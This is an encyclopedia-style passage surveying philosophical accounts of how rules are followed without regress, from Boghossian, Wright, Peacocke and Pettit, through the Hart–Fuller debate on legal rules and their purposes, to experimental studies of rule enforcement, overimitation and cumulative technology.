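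Eric Marcus, as Blake-Turner describes his view, holds that an inference consists in taking the premises to support the conclusion, whereas Blake-Turner holds that the taking consists in the inference. On Marcus's view, the taking replaces the rule, and it is missing when one thought merely causes another. Blake-Turner thinks Marcus has trouble extending this account beyond deduction. Reiland also lists Christian Kietzmann among both the critics of the view that inferring is following a rule and the philosophers who have offered an alternative.

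The question was still open in June 2025, when Boghossian gave the talk "Guidance By Rules" at a conference in Italy and Wright replied. The programme from IUSS Pavia (2025) also lists Anandi Hattiangadi's "Unruly Reasoning" and a talk by Corine Besson on a "particular-first" view of deductive reasoning.

### Where the premises come from

Wright, Valaris, Hlobil and Blake-Turner all deny that inferring is following a rule. If they are right, Boghossian's regress stops, whichever of their accounts is best. The office worker would then go from her policy and the email to "answer it immediately" without having to apply a rule of inference.

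Wright arguably leaves acting for a reason as unexplained as Boghossian leaves rule-following, but his account avoids a further problem. A rule is general, so Boghossian must explain how a person gets from it to the case in front of her, and calling rule-following primitive does not explain this. The problem does not arise if her reasons for a conclusion are simply her premises, because she then has nothing further to apply.

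Under Wright's proposal, the worker also no longer needs the minor premise that her policy and her belief about the email have the form an inference rule requires. But she must still judge that the email rule's trigger condition holds. The Simple Proposal explains what she does once she accepts her premises, and she can't have inferred all of them from others. Even Luke has to recognise the bicycle as Drew's before he can reason about where Drew is.

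Valaris relies on recognition to explain the inference as well as its premises. He compares seeing that a possibility would make a statement true to picking out Barack Obama in a crowd, which people do without inferring that it's him from their general knowledge about him. A child who calls a new tomato red does something similar. If Wright is correct that she has no prior judgement to go on, she isn't inferring anything, so a better theory of inference will not explain how she does it.

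## 2012 to 2026: Accounts of how a rule is accepted and applied without inference

A child who calls a new tomato red is probably not inferring anything, and the same might be true of an office worker who answers an email because of a policy. As a way out of his antinomy, Boghossian tentatively suggested that applying a rule is primitive, in which case the policy itself is the worker's reason for answering this email. This goes further than his earlier view that the contents of intentions are irreducible. Someone could accept that nothing more basic makes the worker's intention an intention about email, and still expect an explanation of how she applies it to the message on her screen.

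Wright agrees that people must sometimes act on an intention without inferring anything from it. If the worker first inferred "answer it immediately", she would still have to act on that conclusion, and if acting always took another inference, she would never start typing. But an intention to answer this email is about this email, whereas her policy is about email in general. When a customer's question and a receipt from an online shop arrive together, the same policy leads her to answer one and ignore the other. Something has to connect the policy with the difference between the two messages. Explanations have to stop somewhere, but Boghossian's proposal leaves this connection unexplained, and it was the step that seemed puzzling in the first place.

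Wright sets two conditions, one for each regress, on whatever connects accepting a rule to applying it. It can't itself be a case of following a rule, and it can't always depend on a prior judgement that the rule's condition holds.

### Peacocke's rule for "round"

Christopher Peacocke's account, which Wright discusses in the same replies, meets the second condition. Peacocke holds that to have a concept is to have tacit knowledge of a rule that determines what falls under it. Tacit knowledge is information that a person uses without being able to state it. According to the rule for "round", a thing is round if and only if it has the same shape that things are represented as having when someone experiences them as round. *Truly Understood*, a review of Peacocke's 2008 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, points out that if a rule determines what a concept refers to, it may also help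 to explain why people ought to apply the concept on some grounds and not on others.

Suppose a woman looks at a plate. In Wright's description of the account, she comes to judge that it is round in roughly these steps:

1. She has an experience of the plate as round.
2. Her tacit knowledge of the rule for "round", perhaps together with other information, leads her to appreciate that this experience is a reason to judge that the plate is round.
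3. She judges that it is round.

The transition in the second step is subpersonal, so the rule-follower doesn't consciously reason from the rule. The account stops the minor-premise regress because she doesn't have to judge first that the rule's condition holds. An experience, a belief, an apparent memory or the state of finding something obvious can trigger her judgement.

Wright asks what gives these tacit states their content. Peacocke suggests that it may come from what the states cause people to do. But they mainly cause judgements and remarks, which already have content. It is hard to see how one could infer from a woman's judgements about round things that her tacit state is about roundness, without assuming that the judgements themselves are about roundness and not some similar property. Gareth Evans had avoided this difficulty with a less demanding account of tacit knowledge. For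 him, a speaker who tacitly knows that "London" refers to London is disposed to understand sentences containing "London" in a certain way. This describes what the speaker can do but doesn't explain how she does it, as Peacocke wants to.

### The regress of subpersonal states

Peacocke's account does less to solve the inference problem. Boghossian had pointed out that a brain can no more complete an infinite series of inferences than a person can. Wright works out in detail how the regress would arise. Suppose that some system, such as a person's brain, contains the rule "if P, do A":

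1. State 1 registers the rule, and State 2 registers that P.
2. The system moves from these to State 3, which registers "do A". It then does A because it is in State 3.
3. The move to State 3 was a good one, since the rule and P together entail "do A". But for the move to be rational in the sense that interests Peacocke, the system must have made it because of that entailment.
4. So there must have been a State 4, which registered that the system was to make the move to State 3.
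5. The system must have reached State 4 rationally as well, by a move from states that contained more general information. That move needs a further state to direct it, and so on.

The regress depends on two assumptions. The first is that a move is rational only if the system is in a specific state that directs it to make that move. The second is that a system can generally get into such a state only by moving from more general information. Wright doubts that anyone can give up the second, since a system that deals with new cases can't have a separate instruction ready for each. He therefore gives up the first and holds that some moves in any rational system must be "merely licensed", meaning that they fit a rule although nothing in the system directs it to make them. Wright calls this "brute rationality".

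If some moves are like this, others may be too. Once the woman sees the plate as round, perhaps her training just disposes her to judge that it is round. The rule for "round" would then describe a pattern in her judgements without being anywhere in her head. Peacocke could insist that final judgements need a state to direct them even though the steps leading up to them do not, but Wright sees no obvious reason to treat the two differently.

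Wright also presents a complaint that a defender of this simpler view might make. On Peacocke's account, scientists could discover that a woman whose judgements had always seemed impeccable was not rational, because her brain produced them in the wrong way. It would be odd to treat other abilities like this, since a tennis player who reliably picks the right shot is skilled whatever process in her brain produces her choices. The comparison is less persuasive for following a rule, where the cause of an act matters, as it did in Boghossian's case of the malicious scientist.

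### Horwich's natural regularities

Paul Horwich would probably accept the ACRE model for rules that people consult, such as the rule for castling. But he thinks most speech and belief involve only implicit rule-following, which doesn't require anyone to have accepted a rule. As Wright explains the view, ideal laws govern how people use words much as laws of nature govern falling stones. A speaker need not carry any information about the law for "red", just as a stone carries none about gravity.

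Unlike stones, speakers criticise one another, and they qualify, withdraw and apologise for what they have said. For Horwich, this is why a child can use "red" incorrectly. Correction does not bring back the regress, because it is itself a basic tendency, and people don't consult rules about when to correct each other. Horwich's view meets both of Wright's conditions, since the child has no instruction to apply and doesn't need to judge whether an instruction's condition holds.

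Wright replies that if acceptance is essential to following a rule, then Horwich has described regularities rather than rule-following. He also thinks Horwich's view loses the difference between doing the right thing and doing it for the right reasons. Suppose two jurors always vote as the evidence warrants, one because she weighs it and the other because of a quirk that produces the same votes. If being rational is just being disposed to believe what it is rational to believe, whatever the cause, then both are equally rational. Horwich could point out that the first juror would change her vote if someone discredited a witness. But a sufficiently elaborate quirk would make the second juror change his vote too, and most people would still think that only the first had been moved by the evidence.

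Wright also doubts that the laws exist. What a person says on seeing a square table depends on their other beliefs and on what they want, including whether they want to deceive someone. Horwich tries to avoid this problem by looking for laws about sentences in a language of thought, where nobody is trying to communicate. Wright answers that whether a person accepts a sentence in that language still depends on their background information and how they weigh evidence and risk. Grammar is a better candidate for Horwich's treatment. What counts as grammatical doesn't vary with a speaker's beliefs or wants, and speakers don't know the principles behind it, whereas people choose a word like "square" partly because they know what it means.

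### Miller on custom and training

Alex Miller wants to keep the worker's intention and drop only the inference. In a 2015 paper he argued that Wittgenstein contrasts obeying a rule blindly with relying on an interpretation of it, so the blind follower may still have an intention with the rule as its content. As Swindlehurst explains in *Blind Rule-Following and the Regress of Motivations*, Miller replaces the inference in Boghossian's argument with a "rule-mediated transition", which custom, practice and training sustain. The worker's move from her policy and the new email to "answer it immediately" conforms to MP*, the inference rule in Boghossian's regress, but she does not follow MP* in making it.

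Swindlehurst adds that she may have excellent reasons for accepting the policy. In Miller's view, she lacks a reason for taking it to require her to answer this email now.

The usual objection is that Miller has described one state causing another rather than a rational step. Reiland reports that Miller takes the objection to be about deviant causes, as when an intention produces the intended act by an abnormal route, and thinks that points about custom and training exclude them. Reiland finds this unsatisfactory because saying the causal route was normal doesn't explain how the worker takes the policy and the email to support answering. Training can also produce responses that have little to do with a rule. If the worker's manager used to shout at her about late replies, she may now reach nervously for the keyboard whenever an email arrives. Miller would need to explain why this response,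 which also comes from her training, is not a case of applying the policy.

Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss raise a related problem for Wittgenstein's appeal to practices. They think a practice is only a regularity in what people do, and a regularity doesn't distinguish following a rule from merely conforming to it. Someone walking down a corridor puts one foot in front of the other regularly, but she isn't following a rule that tells her to. Swindlehurst answers that the relevant practices are regularities that result from an intention to comply. This distinguishes the worker from the person in the corridor, but it doesn't address Reiland's objection about how the worker gets from her intention to her act.

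Glüer and Wikforss also raise their own regress against the view that a rule guides every belief. To be guided by a rule in believing that it is raining, they argue, a person must want to believe what accords with the rule, and must believe that believing it is raining accords with it. A rule must guide this second belief too, so it requires a third. This closely resembles the minor-premise regress. Swindlehurst tries to stop it as Miller does, by saying that training leads the person to form the second belief without any justification for it. But the view requires that a rule guide her in forming that belief, and it is then unclear in what sense one does.

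### Ginsborg's primitive sense of correctness

Hannah Ginsborg does not think people in basic cases need to be guided by a rule at all. As Reiland describes her view, an ordinary pupil who has learned the "+2" series has two dispositions. He is disposed to write 1002 after 1000, and to take this to be correct in light of what he wrote before. The first disposition determines which series he is continuing, and the second is supposed to distinguish understanding from the output of an automaton.

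Ginsborg's account resembles Broome's idea that an answer seems right to the person who gives it. But for Broome the answer seems right relative to a rule, whereas Ginsborg's pupil needs no rule to compare it with. His sense that 1002 is correct is also not his reason for writing it. He therefore has nothing to apply and needs no minor premise. A child who calls a tomato red could be in the same position.

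The first disposition is open to Kripke's objections. The second raises the question of what the pupil takes his answer to be. A sceptic could suggest that he takes it to be "quorrect", which means correct until some future date and not afterwards. Ginsborg replies that nobody can reinterpret the concept of correctness in this way, but Reiland thinks she needs to say more about why.

Reiland's own objection is more damaging because it doesn't depend on scepticism. Suppose two people each look at an artwork that resembles a table and say "This is a table". One has mistaken it for a real table, while the other knows what it is and has just decided to use "table" for fake ones too. Both respond with the word and take their response to be correct, but only the first has made a mistake. It is natural to explain the difference by what each intended to do with the word, but Ginsborg has no obvious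 way to describe those intentions in terms of dispositions and a sense of correctness. Lying is also a problem for her account. Someone who calls a table an artwork to deceive a friend is using "artwork" with its usual meaning, though she is not disposed to call tables artworks or to take it as correct when she does.

Reiland concludes that the account works best for thought and for activities like continuing a series, where people cannot deliberately misuse a concept the way they can misuse a word. That restriction would not matter much for Wright's basic cases, because a liar has to recognise the table before she can misdescribe it, and the account could still apply to her recognising it. But the pupil who writes 1004 feels just as sure that he has gone on correctly, so a sense of correctness cannot by itself make an answer right.

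### Pettit's genealogy

In *A Pragmatic Genealogy of Rule-Following*, Philip Pettit asks how creatures who didn't yet follow rules could have started to. He imagines "humanoids" who are otherwise like human beings. He focuses mainly on basic rules, which concern properties that people can recognise but not define, such as being a game or being crimson. The humanoids come to follow such rules in three stages.

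The first is sensitisation. A pigeon that finds food behind triangular doors learns to peck at them whatever their colour. Humanoids learn in the same way to respond to edible plants and dangerous animals. But the pigeon attends only to particular doors. It can't think about the property of being triangular, so it can't try to identify triangular doors correctly.

The second stage is joint action. Humanoids who hunt together have to think of a kind of animal as what the others are after, and they would benefit from a word for it, such as "tigroo". They can now think about the kind as well as about particular animals. But if two of them disagree about whether some animal is a tigroo, each might give up on the hunt and walk away. If each uses the word only as his own inclination prompts him, he cannot be wrong, and Pettit thinks that nobody can try to follow a rule unless it is clear that he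 might fail.

Teaching changes this. A teacher and a learner assume that they are trying to pick out the same kind of animal, and each regards the other as generally able to do it. If they disagree, at least one of them must have made a mistake, and they look for the cause, such as being too far away or colour-blind. They can usually find out who was wrong by asking what most other people would say. They treat the majority's view as evidence about the animal, and don't defer to it just to agree. In time they learn which conditions cause mistakes. A humanoid can then try to call only tigroos "tigroo" while knowing that she may fail, and Pettit counts this as following a rule.

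She usually need not think about any of this. Pettit compares her with a cowboy who rides behind his herd and steps in only when an animal strays. A person may take a pepper for a tomato out of habit, but she will reconsider when she bites into it. Pettit also compares the humanoids with friends who know the way across a mountain park, although none of them could draw a map of it. At each landmark they can tell where to go next, and if one of them takes a wrong turn, the others are likely to correct her.

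Pettit's account partly answers Boghossian's earlier objection about favourable conditions. The humanoids don't have to know in advance which conditions are favourable, because they find out by investigating their disagreements. Pettit also allows that everyone may be wrong for a long time. Whole generations may have missed violet, for example. He mentions a suggestion that evolution has recently made people more sensitive to the colour, which would explain why painters hardly used it before the 1860s.

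Miller has suggested that Pettit's story is circular, because the humanoids may already have to follow rules to take part in it. To settle a dispute by asking what the majority thinks, they seem to need the concepts of disagreement and mistake, and they must apply these correctly. Pettit replies that the necessary assumptions are built into what they do. A learner whose teacher shakes her head just looks at the animal again, and needn't have any theory about why. This is a reasonable description of that learner, but it is less convincing for one who works out that distance caused the mistake, since she seems to be applying a general idea about distance to a new case.

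Pettit's reply also does not show that the humanoids are all tracking the same property, which they only assume. If their inclinations would diverge only in cases that never arise, no disagreement would ever reveal this, and Kripke's sceptic could still ask which property they had been tracking. So Pettit explains how people come to treat their own judgements as fallible better than he explains what they are fallible about. He explicitly sets aside Boghossian's more general problem, but his account does bear on the minor-premise problem, because a humanoid's sensitivity to tigroos prompts her to call one a tigroo without any prior judgement.

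### Rules as equilibria

Some philosophers have used game theory to explain how people's interactions could make one answer correct and another incorrect. Matthíasson (2022), in *Rules as constitutive practices defined by correlated equilibria*, starts from David Lewis's example of two people who want to meet and don't mind where. Each does best by going wherever the other goes. If both go to the station, either would do worse by going somewhere else alone, so their choices are in equilibrium.

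Matthíasson combines this with the idea of a constitutive practice, one that makes certain actions possible. A person can score a goal only in a game such as football, whose rules determine what a goal is. If every practice of this kind needed rules, and every rule needed a practice, there would be another regress. Matthíasson therefore proposes that in a basic constitutive practice the equilibrium determines what counts as taking part. Jones means addition by "+" because she takes part in a practice in which answering 125 to 68 + 57 belongs to the equilibrium and answering 5 does not. The equilibrium gives her a standard of correctness but does not guide her, and Matthíasson concludes that we have strong reason to deny that rules govern language.

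*What Is It to Follow a Rule?* uses similar ideas differently, to defend the Intention View. Its reply to Kripke is that a person's intention has a definite content because she takes part in the basic practice of using the words that express the rule. Its reply to Boghossian is that a built-in mental mechanism, of the kind Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum describe, responds to the "if … then" structure of what she intends, and that the resulting movement of thought belongs to a basic practice of inferring. She therefore doesn't need a further intention to follow MP*, and the regress stops after the first round.

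Wright's argument makes some undirected steps unavoidable, so it is no objection that this step is undirected. But if a mechanism produces the step, Boghossian would ask why the worker, and not just her brain, has drawn the conclusion. The appeal to a practice of inferring is presumably meant to answer this. Yet Boghossian's depressive may be a full member of the same practice, and the account still has to explain why his train of thought falls outside it and hers does not.

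In *Rule-following as Coordination*, Sillari also tries to reduce rule-following to equilibrium in a coordination game, and asks whether the reduction can go further. On Lewis's theory, people coordinate by repeating what worked before. If two friends met under the station clock last Tuesday, they will go there again. But they could also repeat their success by meeting only on Tuesdays, or under whichever clock is nearest. To coordinate, they must already agree about what counts as doing the same thing, which was the difficulty with Wittgenstein's pupil.

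The accounts reject different assumptions, and several of them address only one of the two problems:

| Account | Assumption it rejects | Inference problem | Minor-premise problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boghossian: applying a rule is primitive | Acting on a general rule takes an inference | Answers it, if the proposal makes sense | Not addressed |
| Peacocke: tacit knowledge | Every rational judgement needs a prior judgement | Answers it only if some steps merely fit a rule | Answers it |
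| Horwich: natural regularities | Following a rule always requires accepting it | Answers it | Answers it |
| Miller: custom and training | Acting on a general rule takes an inference | Answers it, if the trained step is rational | Not addressed |
| Ginsborg: sense of correctness | Going on correctly requires guidance by a rule | Answers it for basic cases | Answers it for basic cases |
| Pettit: sensitisation, joint action and teaching | Following a rule for a property requires a definition of it | Set aside | Answers it for basic properties |
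| *What Is It to Follow a Rule?*: mechanism and practice | Inferring requires an intention to follow a rule of inference | Answers it, if the inference is the person's own | Not addressed |

A philosopher could combine two of these answers. For example, a driver might see that a traffic light is red without first judging anything else, as Peacocke allows, and her training might sustain the transition from seeing this to braking, as Miller holds.

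## 1958 to 2026: How people extend a rule with and without its purpose

A driver can brake at a red light without knowing what traffic lights are for. But rule-makers cannot foresee every case, and when an unusual one comes up, people often ask about the rule's rationale, which legal philosophers usually call its purpose. In 1958 H. L. A. Hart and Lon Fuller disagreed in the *Harvard Law Review* about how far anyone can apply a rule without considering its purpose.

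### Vehicles in the park

In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, Hart (1958) imagines a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly forbids cars, but it is less clear whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart thinks that a general word such as "vehicle" must have a core of settled meaning, or people could not use it to communicate, but that it will always have a "penumbra" of debatable cases around that core.

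On the modus ponens model, a park keeper who turns away a cyclist reasons like this:

- **Rule:** If something is a vehicle, nobody may take it into the park.
- **Minor premise:** This bicycle is a vehicle.
- **Conclusion:** Nobody may take this bicycle into the park.

The inference is valid and the keeper can see the bicycle, but she doesn't know whether to accept the minor premise. Hart points out that logic can't help her decide, since it shows only that if she counts bicycles as vehicles, she must keep this one out. He thinks a good decision about such a case has to draw on some idea of what the rule ought to achieve. He criticises judges who instead pick out a few features of an ordinary car, such as running on land, carrying a person and moving under its own power, and treat them as the definition of "vehicle" in every context. Such a judge would ban an electric toy car and admit bicycles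 and aeroplanes, and Hart says we might as well toss a penny.

The keeper can give a reason for counting the bicycle as a vehicle, for example that cyclists knock people over, whereas a child who calls a tomato red has nothing further to cite. The keeper's reason is an application reason, but she could not have found it without some idea of the rule's rationale.

Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, replies that purpose matters in the clear cases too. In Fuller's view, the keeper can turn away a noisy car without stopping to think because she would have to exclude it whether the rule was meant to keep the park quiet or to protect walkers. He imagines that some local patriots want to mount a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. Other citizens think it would be an eyesore and cite the rule against vehicles. Fuller asks whether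 Hart would put this truck in the core or the penumbra.

In *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, Schauer (2008) argues that the truck is a poor example for Fuller's purposes. Someone could say that a truck fixed to a pedestal is no longer a vehicle, so the rule's wording doesn't cover it and doesn't conflict with the rule's purpose. Schauer also thinks the example counts against Fuller's own view of language. If the patriots had wanted to plant a bed of poppies, nobody would have thought of citing the rule. The truck is a difficult case only because a truck is a vehicle and a poppy isn't, and people can tell this without knowing why the park has the rule. This seems right, and it defeats Fuller's claim that nobody can ever tell whether a rule covers a case without considering the rule's purpose. It doesn't refute his more plausible suggestion that a sensible official would let the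 truck in.

### Two men in a railway station

Fuller's other example separates text and purpose more cleanly. He imagines a statute that makes it an offence, with a fine of five dollars, to sleep in any railway station. Its obvious target is someone who treats the station as a bedroom and keeps tired passengers off the benches. Police bring two men before a judge. One was waiting for a delayed train at three in the morning, and the officer found him sitting upright and snoring gently. The other had brought a blanket and pillow and settled down for the night, but the officer arrested him before he could fall asleep. If we add a man who had settled down in the same way and was sound asleep, there are three cases:

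- **The man asleep under a blanket.** He slept, and he was using the station as a bedroom. The text and the purpose both count against him, so the judge can fine him without deciding which matters more.
- **The passenger.** He slept, so the text covers him. But he was only waiting for his train, and fining him would not free any benches for other passengers. The rule is overinclusive, because its wording covers something that its purpose gives no reason to forbid.
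- **The man who was still awake.** He had not slept, so the text does not cover him, though he was doing what the statute exists to prevent. Here the rule is underinclusive.

Fuller asks whether a judge who fined the man with the pillow and released the passenger would be unfaithful to the law. Such a judge might take "sleep" to mean something like stretching out on a bench to spend the night. Schauer prefers this example to the truck because sleep is a physiological state and the passenger was undoubtedly asleep, so a judge who releases him can't say that the rule's words didn't apply to him.

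Courts have faced conflicts of this kind. In *Riggs v. Palmer* (New York, 1889), Elmer Palmer had murdered his grandfather, whose will left him property. The majority ruled against Palmer, but both they and the dissenting judges agreed that the statute on wills, read literally, gave him the inheritance.

Hart later moved some way towards Fuller. According to Schauer, Hart conceded in 1983 that a legal system could use purpose or intention, rather than ordinary meaning, to decide which cases belong to a rule's core, but still denied that every legal system must.

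### Rules that bind against their purpose

Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, explains why someone might want a judge to fine the passenger even if everyone can see that the fine would be pointless. His explanation depends on what it is to treat something as a rule. Suppose a legislature wants only responsible people to drive and sets the minimum age at sixteen. It knows that some fifteen-year-olds would drive responsibly and that some adults won't. If police officers could disregard the age limit whenever they thought it a bad guide to responsibility, it would be only a rule of thumb. Schauer thinks people treat the limit as a rule when they take it as a reason to keep a fifteen-year-old off the road even if she would drive well. In his terms, they have "entrenched" the generalisation about age, so that it still counts even where applying it doesn't serve its purpose.

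Schauer allows for intermediate attitudes. An official might be willing to depart from the rule but count the value of having a rule among the reasons for sticking to it. He regards these attitudes as points on a continuum.

Schauer values entrenched rules mainly because they limit what officials can decide. An officer enforcing a 55-mile-an-hour limit has to find out how fast a car was going, while an officer told only to ensure safe driving has to decide what safe driving is, and she may be wrong. People who want to deny her that power have to accept that following the rule will sometimes give bad results.

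Whether an official narrows or widens a rule also seems to matter. If a restaurant's sign reads "No dogs allowed", a waiter who lets in a well-behaved guide dog narrows the rule, while a waiter who turns away a man with a pig or a bear widens it. Schauer observes that an official who widens a rule appears to assume more authority than one who narrows it, although he adds that this depends on whether one worries more about officials interfering too much or failing to act.

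Entrenchment complicates the idea of accepting a rule. Two employees may both accept "answer any email that calls for an answer immediately". One would follow it as policy even when a reply was obviously pointless, while the other regards it as a rough guide to keeping customers happy. They will behave alike for months and then disagree about an email from a customer who has asked for a reply next week. On the ACRE model, each may be following a rule she accepts, but what they have accepted differs slightly.

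### What the text settles

Suppose a new park keeper has read the sign about vehicles and knows nothing else about the rule. She can turn away a family car and admit a gardener with a tray of poppies, and she can give an application reason in both cases. She can only decide about a bicycle arbitrarily. She also can't tell whether to make an exception for the memorial, because she doesn't know how strictly the council wants her to follow the wording.

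She may also fail to notice that the memorial calls for special thought. If she doesn't know what the rule is for, she may not see a relevant difference between a truck that will stand on a pedestal for fifty years and one delivering ice cream. This is probably a worse handicap than her uncertainty about bicycles, because she is aware of that uncertainty and can ask someone.

Telling her the purpose would help, but how much depends on what it is. If the council wanted quiet, she can admit bicycles and perhaps a silent electric car. If it wanted to protect pedestrians, she must keep out the electric car and perhaps a fast cyclist. If it wanted both, she has to weigh the two aims. She must still be able to recognise a noise or a danger, and explaining the purpose doesn't teach her that. She also still needs the text, because someone who knew only that the council wanted a quiet park might admit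 silent cars and turn away a brass band.

### Whether people judge by text or by purpose

Hart and Fuller made assumptions about how people actually apply rules. In *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park*, Struchiner, Hannikainen and de Almeida (2020) tested these assumptions in four studies with volunteers recruited mostly through social media. Many of the volunteers in the later studies had studied law, but the main pattern was much the same whether or not they were included.

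In one study, 272 people read that a restaurant owner had banned dogs after a customer's dog ran about and barked, and that he wanted to prevent such nuisances. Each person then judged four of eight possible breaches. Nearly everyone said that a badly behaved dog broke the rule, and 90% said the same of a quiet dog that a customer had brought in her bag and that could pass for a toy. Only 23% thought that a cat broke the rule, and 7% thought that a goldfish did. For a guide dog, the figure was 48%.

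Neither the rule's text nor its stated purpose explains why people treated the guide dog and the quiet dog so differently. On average, participants rated both as clearly dogs and as about equally unlikely to bother other customers. Perhaps they thought that nobody could fairly exclude a guide dog, or assumed that any such ban has an unstated exception. In either case, they relied on something the owner had not told them.

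For the next study, Struchiner and colleagues constructed cases like those of the men in the station. Two hundred volunteers judged cases under four rules, about shoes in a house, vehicles in a park, sleeping in a station and phones in class. For each rule, one case violated both its text and its purpose, one violated only the text, one only the purpose, and one neither. *Understanding rule enforcement using drift diffusion models* (Engelmann, Hannikainen and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison with 119 people, who each judged 96 cases under eight rules, with eight seconds for each answer. The examples in the table come from the rule "no shoes in the house", whose purpose is to keep the floor clean, but the percentages are for all the rules in each experiment.

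| Example | What it violates | "Rule violated": Struchiner and colleagues | "Rule violated": Engelmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muddy shoes | Text and purpose | 93% | 95% |
| Clean new shoes | Text only | 62% | 65% |
| Dirty bare feet | Purpose only | 22% | 26% |
| Clean bare feet | Neither | 4% | 4% |

The close agreement suggests that the result is robust. When text and purpose conflict, most people go by the text, but a large minority do not. The park rule was an exception in the earlier experiment. Its example of a harmless vehicle was a toy car, and most people seem to have thought that a toy car isn't a car.

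Engelmann and colleagues also measured how long people took to answer. The median time was about 2.3 seconds when text and purpose agreed, 3.0 seconds when someone had violated only the text, and 2.7 seconds when someone had violated only the purpose. So people who answered by the text had often considered the purpose too, which slowed them down.

The preference for the text depends partly on what else the experimenters ask. In the last study by Struchiner and colleagues, 364 people rated on a scale from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that someone had broken a rule. Some of them also rated whether the person was morally to blame. Among those asked about blame, cases that violated only the text scored 4.58 on average and cases that violated only the purpose scored 3.45. Among the others, the scores were 3.46 and 3.54, so the text no longer had an advantage.

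One explanation is that people dislike saying that a man with clean new shoes broke the rule, because it sounds like an accusation. Once they can say that he did nothing wrong, they are willing to add that he broke it. On this account, the ordinary concept of a rule is about the text alone, and sympathy distorts how people apply it. Alternatively, purpose may be part of the concept. Almeida, Struchiner and Hannikainen (2023), in *Rule is a dual character concept*, distinguish two ways it could be. People might combine text and purpose into a single standard, or they might have two standards and so be able to say that the man broke the rule in one sense but not in another. The view with two standards fits Fuller's passenger well, since it is natural to say that he broke the rule but didn't really do what it forbids.

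Hannikainen and colleagues (2022), in *Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism*, found the preference for a rule's text across 15 countries, though its strength varied considerably. It was stronger among legal experts than among other people. Pairs of people also became more literal when they played a game that rewarded both players for giving the same answer without communicating. People who disagree about a rule's purpose can usually still agree on its literal meaning, so following the text helps them match a stranger's judgements.

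In the experiments by Struchiner and by Engelmann, all the participants knew both the rule's text and its purpose, and judged what somebody else had done. Their answers show what people count as breaking a rule, but not whether people who know the purpose handle a new case better than people who don't.

### A rule with no apparent purpose

People will conform to a rule even when they can see no point in it. *Why people follow rules* (Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo, 2025) reports online experiments with 14,034 participants. In the basic version, a participant moves a circle across a screen to a finishing line, past a red traffic light. She starts with 20 units of money and loses one every second. She reads in the instructions that the rule is to wait for the light to turn green, and that she will earn most by moving as fast as possible. Jumping the light carries no penalty and harms no one.

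Seventy per cent of 4,970 participants waited at the light. When the experimenters checked beforehand that participants understood what waiting would cost them, 58% of 2,762 still waited. To test whether people were just behaving as they would at real traffic lights, Gächter and colleagues replaced the light with a cross that disappeared from a grey area, and 60% waited for the cross to disappear.

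These people did not need a rationale to know what the rule required, but the experiment never presented them with a doubtful case, such as a light stuck on red. It also leaves open why they waited, since they all do the same thing on the screen whatever their reason. Gächter and colleagues found that most observers regarded waiting as socially appropriate, and they conclude that many participants respected the rule for its own sake while others wanted to do what they thought people expected. Someone who waits only because others would disapprove is still acting on the rule in a way, but someone who waits because she has misunderstood the payments may not be.

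### Copying without understanding

In the traffic-light experiment someone stated the rule, but learners who have only a demonstration must work out which parts of it matter. In *Causal Knowledge and Imitation/Emulation Switching in Chimpanzees and Children* (2005), Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed young chimpanzees at an African sanctuary and three- and four-year-old children how to get a reward out of a puzzle box with a stick. The demonstrator first poked the stick into the top of the box, which had no effect because a barrier separated the top from the reward, and then used the stick to pull the reward out through an opening in the front.

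When the box was opaque and hid the barrier, the chimpanzees copied both the useless and the useful actions. With a transparent box, they mostly left out the useless ones. The children copied everything in both conditions, even though they could have seen through the transparent box that some of the actions had no effect.

Psychologists call this overimitation, and they disagree about its cause. In *The Hidden Structure of Overimitation* (2007), Derek Lyons, Andrew Young and Frank Keil first trained children to point out which of an adult's actions were silly, such as tapping a jar with a feather before unscrewing the lid. The children still copied useless actions on new objects, even when warned not to. Lyons and colleagues concluded that children automatically assume that whatever an adult does on purpose is part of what makes the object work.

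Ben Kenward, Markus Karlsson and Joanna Persson (2011) reached a different conclusion in *Over-imitation is better explained by norm learning than by distorted causal learning*. When they asked five-year-olds about the actions, most could explain what a necessary action was for, but were unsure about the purpose of an unnecessary one and did not say that it was needed to get the reward. Kenward and colleagues suggest that the children had learned a norm from the demonstration, that one ought to perform the action, without knowing why. If so, the children resemble the new employee who answers every email at once because that is the policy.

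It is less clear how common overimitation is outside Western societies. In *Overimitation in Kalahari Bushman Children*, Mark Nielsen and Keyan Tomaselli (2010) found it in Bushman communities in southern Africa. But in *Cultural Variation in the Use of Overimitation by the Aka and Ngandu of the Congo Basin*, Richard Berl and Barry Hewlett (2015) found little of it among Aka children.

Copying every step is sensible for a learner who can't tell which ones matter, since she will at least include the right ones, but it works badly when the situation changes. If the box opened at the back, a child who knew that the stick had to reach the reward could manage, but a child who had only memorised the sequence would have to start again.

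### Improving a wheel

People can also improve on what they copy without understanding why it works. Maxime Derex and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology*. Participants adjusted the position of four weights, one on each spoke of a wheel, to make it roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. The wheel goes faster when its weights are close to the hub, which makes it easier to set spinning, and when its centre of mass begins in the right place, which gives it a better start.

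The participants worked in chains of five. Each person had five attempts, and the next person saw the settings and speeds of the last two. Across 14 chains, later participants made faster wheels. Derex and colleagues tested participants' understanding by showing them pairs of wheels and asking which would be faster, and the last people in the chains did no better than the first.

In another 14 chains, each participant also wrote down a theory of how the wheel worked and passed it on. This made no noticeable difference to the rate of progress. Most theories mentioned only one of the two factors, and people who received such a theory tended to experiment with that factor and learn less about the other. An incomplete explanation can therefore leave a learner worse off than examples alone, because it discourages her from looking at what it leaves out.

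François Osiurak and colleagues (2021) partly replicated the experiment in *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture*. The wheels again improved, but so did participants' understanding. It is therefore disputed whether improvement normally happens without understanding. The replication does not show that the improvement depended on understanding, since people may come to understand a good wheel by looking at it. If someone lengthened the track, a participant who had inherited a fast setting without knowing why it was fast would have little basis for predicting the effect, whereas one who understood the wheel would expect a good start to matter less.

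### Explaining and generalising

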